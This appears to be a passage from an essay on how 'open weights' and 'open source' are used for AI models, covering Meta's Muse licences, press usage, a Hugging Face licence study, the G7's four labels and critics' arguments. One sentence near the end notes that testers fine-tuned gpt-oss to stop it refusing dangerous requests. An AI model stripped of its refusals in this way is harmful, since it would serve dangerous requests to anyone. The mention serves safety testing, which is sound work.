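Meta also said in August that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It released them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The published weights differ slightly from those of the August model. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a team at Meta explains that the company gave this version extra safety training because people would run it without the protective systems around Meta's own services.

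Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open as "open-weight", like Glimmer, but its licence is quite different from Glimmer's. Meta wrote a new one, the Muse Model License, and describes its commercial terms as "limited", with free use for "many developers".

According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), a company that charges customers to use Muse Spark Open on its servers needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in a twelve-month period. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software pay nothing.

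Within ten weeks, Meta had applied the same adjective to Glimmer, which anyone may use for any purpose, and to Muse Spark Open, which a military contractor may not use at all. The adjective fits both models in the access sense but only Glimmer in the licence sense, although Muse Spark Open has "Open" in its name. Three years earlier, Sijbrandij had objected to the same word in the name of Stable Diffusion's licence.

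Not everyone at Meta has adopted the new vocabulary either. In the post "Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights", the PyTorch team also calls the model "a top open source choice for safety". Under the OSI's criteria, the ban on military use would by itself disqualify the model as open source.

### How the press labelled the same models

News agencies used different terms for Muse Glimmer. A Reuters report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), called it an "open-weight model" but said in the same sentence that Zuckerberg had asked for lower barriers to "open-source AI models". The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), did not use "open-weight". It referred accurately to a "permissive" open source licence, but also to Meta's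 long record of "open-sourcing its AI models", which the OSI would dispute.

Nolan's Fortune article had "open-weight AI models" in its headline, but Nolan called them "open-source models" in the first sentence. Even specialists used different terms for Glimmer. SiliconANGLE called it "open-weights", while Hugging Face, which hosts the files, announced it as "open source!" in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

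Agence France-Presse explained the term better in its October coverage of Muse Spark Open. Its report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), conveys the access sense in words a newspaper reader can follow: developers can download the weights of an open-weight model and then customise it. The headline puts "Open" in quotation marks.

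VentureBeat's coverage of gpt-oss shows that the choice of label can have little to do with the licence. The article calls OpenAI's models "open source" throughout, even right after quoting the company's president, Greg Brockman, who called them "open-weight". In a survey of competing models, it lists DeepSeek R1 as "open source, MIT" and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as "open-weights, Apache-2.0". The OSI approves both licences, so the labels would mislead a reader who thought they marked a difference in permissions.

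### Labels and licences on Hugging Face

Developers who publish on Hugging Face are no more consistent. Gabriel Toscano, a master's student in public policy at Duke University whom the OSI was mentoring, studied about 20,000 models there and presented his results in October 2025. He searched for models tagged "open" or "open source" and collected each one's licence, author, description, publication date and latest update. He also looked at the licences the major laboratories use, since smaller developers tend to copy them.

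Nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence, although elsewhere in the talk Toscano puts the figure at "about half". About 23% used Apache 2.0, and MIT was the next most common OSI-approved licence. Many developers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which are not recommended for software. A small but growing share used custom licences, which often use the vocabulary of open source but add restrictions further down. One Qwen licence, for example, grants the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, but restricts products with more than 100 million active users. DeepSeek and Grok licences refer to acceptable use policies that are hosted on other web pages and that the developer can change later.

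The missing licences matter most because a person who downloads an unlicensed model may have no right to modify it or pass it on if copyright covers weights, which is still unsettled. On Toscano's higher figure, at most about 40% of these "open" models could have an open licence, and the real share must be lower because some of those licences restrict use.

Toscano admits that his search returned some models that did not belong. He also did not report how many developers wrote "open weights" rather than "open source", so his figures show how loosely people use "open" but not whether the newer term is replacing the older one. He did find people confusing "open access", "open weights" and "open source". He himself defines open weights as accessible trained parameters, without mentioning a licence. To reduce the confusion, he suggested that platforms such as Hugging Face require developers to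 choose a licence before uploading a model.

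## The G7's labels and what "open weights" concedes

By the spring of 2026, "open weights" could mean that a model's weights were under an open source licence or only that they could be downloaded. On 29 May, the G7's digital ministers met in Paris and adopted a short document, the *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* (G7, 2026). It reserves "Open Weights" for weights under an open source licence and gives restricted weights a different name.

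### Why the ministers wanted shared wording

The ministers wrote that the meaning of "Open-Weight or Open Source AI" was contested. They thought this made people doubt how open such products were, which undermined the benefits of openness. They also hoped that clearer labels would discourage open-washing. In a declaration issued at the same meeting, the G7 added that ambiguity "can undermine trust and weaken AI adoption". This seems plausible for small companies, which may build a product on a downloaded model without a lawyer to spot the clause requiring them to pay once they grow.

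The Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped write the document. It says its staff worked on the draft for three months and took part in the negotiations, both online and in Paris. The OSI was hardly a neutral adviser, since it maintains one of the contested definitions, and the G7's criteria for open source AI broadly follow that definition.

The Vision is not binding and does not change national law. The US government, for example, can ignore the labels when it decides which models its August 2026 exemption covers. At a minimum, the ministers ask anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state which components are available and whether restrictions apply.

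### The four labels

The G7 sorts releases by five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. Every label requires the developer to release the weights and the deployment code free of charge. The other requirements vary:

| Label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | All of it |
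| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | All of it, except what the developer cannot share for legal or technical reasons and must describe instead |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricted, for example by purpose, country or commercial use | Not required | Not required |

The G7's labels are stricter about training data than the OSAID, which accepts a detailed description of the data. The labels accept a description only for data that the developer cannot share. The glossary lists what the description "must should include", a drafting error that leaves it unclear how complete the description has to be.

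The licence affects a model's label more than anything else the developer does. A developer that publishes all its code and data but forbids military use gets the lowest label, "Weights Available", the same as one that publishes only weights and the code to run them. BLOOM, which would probably have met the OSAID but for its licence, would share this label with Llama. The label merges two of Sijbrandij's 2023 categories, one for non-commercial licences and one for licences with ethical limits. Weights published with no licence, which Toscano found to be common on Hugging Face, don't fit any of the four labels.

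### Four releases under the labels

The table below applies the labels to four releases. The public can download all four sets of weights and run them with freely available code.

| Release | Licence | Training code | Training data | G7 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0, with a two-sentence usage policy | Not published | Brief description | Open Weights AI |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Community License | Fine-tuning scripts only | Not published | Weights Available AI |
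| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Not published | One-sentence description | Open Weights AI |
| OLMo | Open source terms | Published | Published | Open Source AI with Open Data |

OpenAI's gpt-oss belongs under "Open Weights AI" unless a very strict reader treats the promise to obey the law as a restriction on use. Llama's licence has a threshold of 700 million users. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, in its list of experimental models, that the licence also incorporates an acceptable-use policy. Either provision would exclude Llama from the category.

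Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version of Glimmer, describes the training data in one sentence, as a mixture of public data, third-party data and information from Meta's own products. Meta could argue that the law prevents it from sharing some of this data, but it would still need to publish the training code and a proper account of the data before Glimmer could qualify for the next label up.

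OLMo's position depends on how strictly one reads the top label. The Open Source Initiative's summary of the Vision describes that label as covering systems whose assets, including the full training data, all come under an open source licence. A developer that trains on web pages usually cannot grant such a licence, because other people own the text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of models, released in October, whose weights and training code are under Apache 2.0. The developers trained the models only on public datasets, but those datasets keep their original licences. A strict reader would place both OLMo and Apertus one step down, under "Open Source AI".

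Llama is open-weight in the access sense, and most journalists and officials would call it that, but it isn't "Open Weights AI" under the G7's labels. Muse Spark Open isn't either, because its licence forbids military use.

The label can differ within one family of models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* lists three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, while the smaller 3B version has a research licence that allows only non-commercial use. Google licensed the code of Gemma 2 under Apache 2.0 but released the weights under its own terms, with a policy on prohibited uses. Someone who checked only the code's licence would mislabel Gemma 2.

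### RedMonk's count

In June 2026 Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk applied the labels to 68 models. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* classified 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available AI and 20 as Open Weights AI. None met the requirements for either open source label, though a few met them in part. IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code, and DeepSeek had released some training code but not the full pipeline.

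O'Grady's finding of zero applies only to leading models. He named OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia as models whose developers publish weights, code and data, but left them out because they weren't "particularly competitive" with the rest.

NVIDIA's Nemotron is a harder case because it is a leading model and NVIDIA publishes a lot of its training data. It may not have been in the sample. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), the May survey behind the count, does not name NVIDIA among the vendors, and O'Grady did not identify the few models he added before June. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, cites Nemotron alongside OLMo as true open source.

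NVIDIA calls its Nemotron models "truly open source" on its product page, but in *LLM Info*, a reference page about Nemotron, it quotes that claim and rejects it, at least in the OSI's sense of the term. Its two reasons concern the licence and the data.

The newest Nemotron models use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models that the Linux Foundation (2026) released the day before the ministers met. The OSI had not approved it. Dolan (2026) submitted it for review on 13 August in *For Approval*. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that by September the discussion had passed 90 messages, with objections that might prevent approval. The licence might satisfy the G7 anyway, since the G7 defines an open source licence by what it permits and offers the OSI's list only as a guide.

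The data are a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA (2026) states on the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra that it has released "major portions" of the pre-training data, the bulk text from which the model first learns. It also lists five private datasets from third parties and nine of its own. Contracts may prevent NVIDIA from sharing the third-party data, but there is no obvious legal or technical reason to withhold its own "Simple Sudoku" dataset.

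Much of the pre-training data that NVIDIA publishes comes with strict conditions. Recipients may use the data only to train their own systems and may not pass it on. NVIDIA can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which recipients must delete every copy.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is therefore Open Weights AI at best, and adding it to RedMonk's sample would have left the count at zero. Marcus is right that NVIDIA offers outsiders far more than OpenAI or Meta does, but the G7's label doesn't show this difference because it also covers OpenAI's gpt-oss.

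### Has the G7 retired "open source AI"?

O'Grady concluded from his count that the G7 was in effect proposing to "deprecate" the term "open source AI" in favour of "open weights". He acknowledged that two of the four labels contain the words "open source", but asked whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can meet it.

I think it does.

A standard that few models meet can still stop the others from claiming to meet it. O'Grady comes close to this view when he suggests that it may not be a bad thing if nobody uses a strict definition. The ministers wrote nothing about retiring the term. They put the two open source labels at the top of their list, and the OSI, which helped them draft it, said it expected the document to create "certainty about Open Source AI". The case for deprecating the term depends on which models RedMonk counted, and a competitive model with published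 code and data would undo it.

Usage since May doesn't support O'Grady either. In August both Hugging Face and Zuckerberg were still using "open source" for models with downloadable weights. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* has since presented RedMonk's reading as what the G7 framework "effectively proposes", so some readers will mistake an analyst's inference for what the ministers intended.

The G7's narrow meaning of "open weights" has not become standard, even at RedMonk. In May, O'Grady used "open weight" for models with restricted licences, such as Llama, and "fully open" for those under Apache or MIT, which is nearly the reverse of the G7's usage. In June he adopted the G7's labels. By September he was using "open weight" in its access sense, for both Llama and gpt-oss.

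### What a developer admits

A developer that calls its model "open-weight" rather than "open source" is usually admitting that it has withheld the training data and training code, which outsiders would need to reproduce the model. Marcus compares such a release to a cake without its recipe, because people can add icing but can't change the ingredients. An outside developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts in its training data cannot remove them and retrain it.

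Outsiders also cannot audit the data. For example, Marcus says, a regulator might want to check it for bias or material about bioweapons, and anyone might want to know how much of the text was under copyright. He suspects that copyright is part of the reason large companies settle for open weights.

Another problem is that the training data may include the questions and answers from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models. A high score may then show only that the model memorised them. RedMonk listed this first among the weaknesses of the benchmarks in its May survey. Someone with the weights can partly test for this by giving the model the first half of a question and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, the question was probably in the data. If it doesn't, the question may still have been there, because a model can learn an answer without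 memorising the wording of the question.

The term "open weights" only implies these concessions. OLMo is also open-weight in the sense that anyone can download it, and NVIDIA uses the term for Nemotron despite publishing trillions of tokens of training data. In the access sense, the term also implies no concession about the licence.

### The charge of open-washing

Marcus objects to the label itself as well as to its misuse. He writes that the term "open-weight" "piggybacks onto all the great press that open-source has" while offering few of the advantages. Open source software earned its reputation by letting people see how a program works and change any part of it.

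Marcus wrote the piece after the New York Times had called a new Meta model "open-source", in quotation marks. That example is a criticism of the newspaper's wording more than of the term "open weights". Marcus even credits Zuckerberg with using "open-weight" correctly, and asks journalists to do the same. Taken literally, "open weights" means only that the weights are open, which is true of Glimmer.

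The charge is stronger when the licence is restrictive, or when people shorten the phrase to "open model" and the listener no longer knows what is open. The G7 addresses both problems by not applying "open" to weights with a restrictive licence and by asking people to say which parts they mean when they use the word. A developer that withholds its data can still use the word "open", which is what Marcus objects to most.

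Schneier has the same complaint about data but sees the term "open weights" as the solution. In November 2024 he called the newly published OSAID "terrible" because, in his view, it allowed secret training data. He argued that training data are a neural network's source code because they determine how it behaves, and proposed the name "open weights" for models released without them.

Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied in the comments that the definition requires developers to release all the data they can legally share. The OSAID's text requires only a description of the data, so he was defending the stronger position in the OSI's FAQ. The G7 later wrote something close to that position into its "Open Source AI" label. But if the developer of a medical model published everything except the patient records it was trained on, and described those in full, the G7 would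 call the model open source, while Schneier would still call it open weights.

### Are the weights the source?

Some developers reject Schneier's premise. The Open Source Definition requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program, and they argue that for a finished model this form is the weights. Hardly anyone changes a model by training a new one from scratch, which costs far more and arguably isn't modification. Even the model's own developer fine-tunes the weights when it wants a small change. By this argument, a model like Glimmer, with an open source licence and code for fine-tuning, should be called open source.

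The usual objection is that weights resemble a compiled program, the machine-readable file that software companies distribute when they want to keep their source code secret. Nobody would call such a file open source just because compiling it was expensive. The comparison is imperfect, because people often fine-tune weights, whereas programmers rarely choose to edit compiled files.

The Open Source Initiative offers no evidence for calling fine-tuning "superficial", and the description is too dismissive. Stanford's Alpaca team used fine-tuning to teach a model to follow instructions, and OpenAI's testers used it to stop gpt-oss from refusing dangerous requests.

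NVIDIA's history with Nemotron is even better evidence, because the company could afford either method. It made the first generation of Nemotron by further training Meta's Llama models to reason better. When it wanted a different architecture for the second generation, it trained a model from scratch. One of its current safety models is still based on Google's Gemma, whose licence terms apply to the result.

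Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, including its skills and how readily it refuses requests, but it is a poor way to change the model's basic design. It is also an unreliable way to remove information. A company can train a model not to repeat a private document, but it can't be sure the information is gone. To produce a model that was never trained on the document, the company would need the training data and code, which the original developer has and would normally use to build the next version.

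The argument from modification also leaves out the freedom to study. With ordinary software, programmers use the source code both to understand the program and to change it. An AI model's weights are enough for many changes, but they reveal very little about what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. Apache 2.0 gives Glimmer's users permission to study it, but not the material they would need to find out how Meta made it.

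That is a good reason to keep "open weights" as a separate name even for freely licensed models. Llama's case doesn't depend on it, because its licence would fail the open source test even if everyone agreed that the weights were the source.
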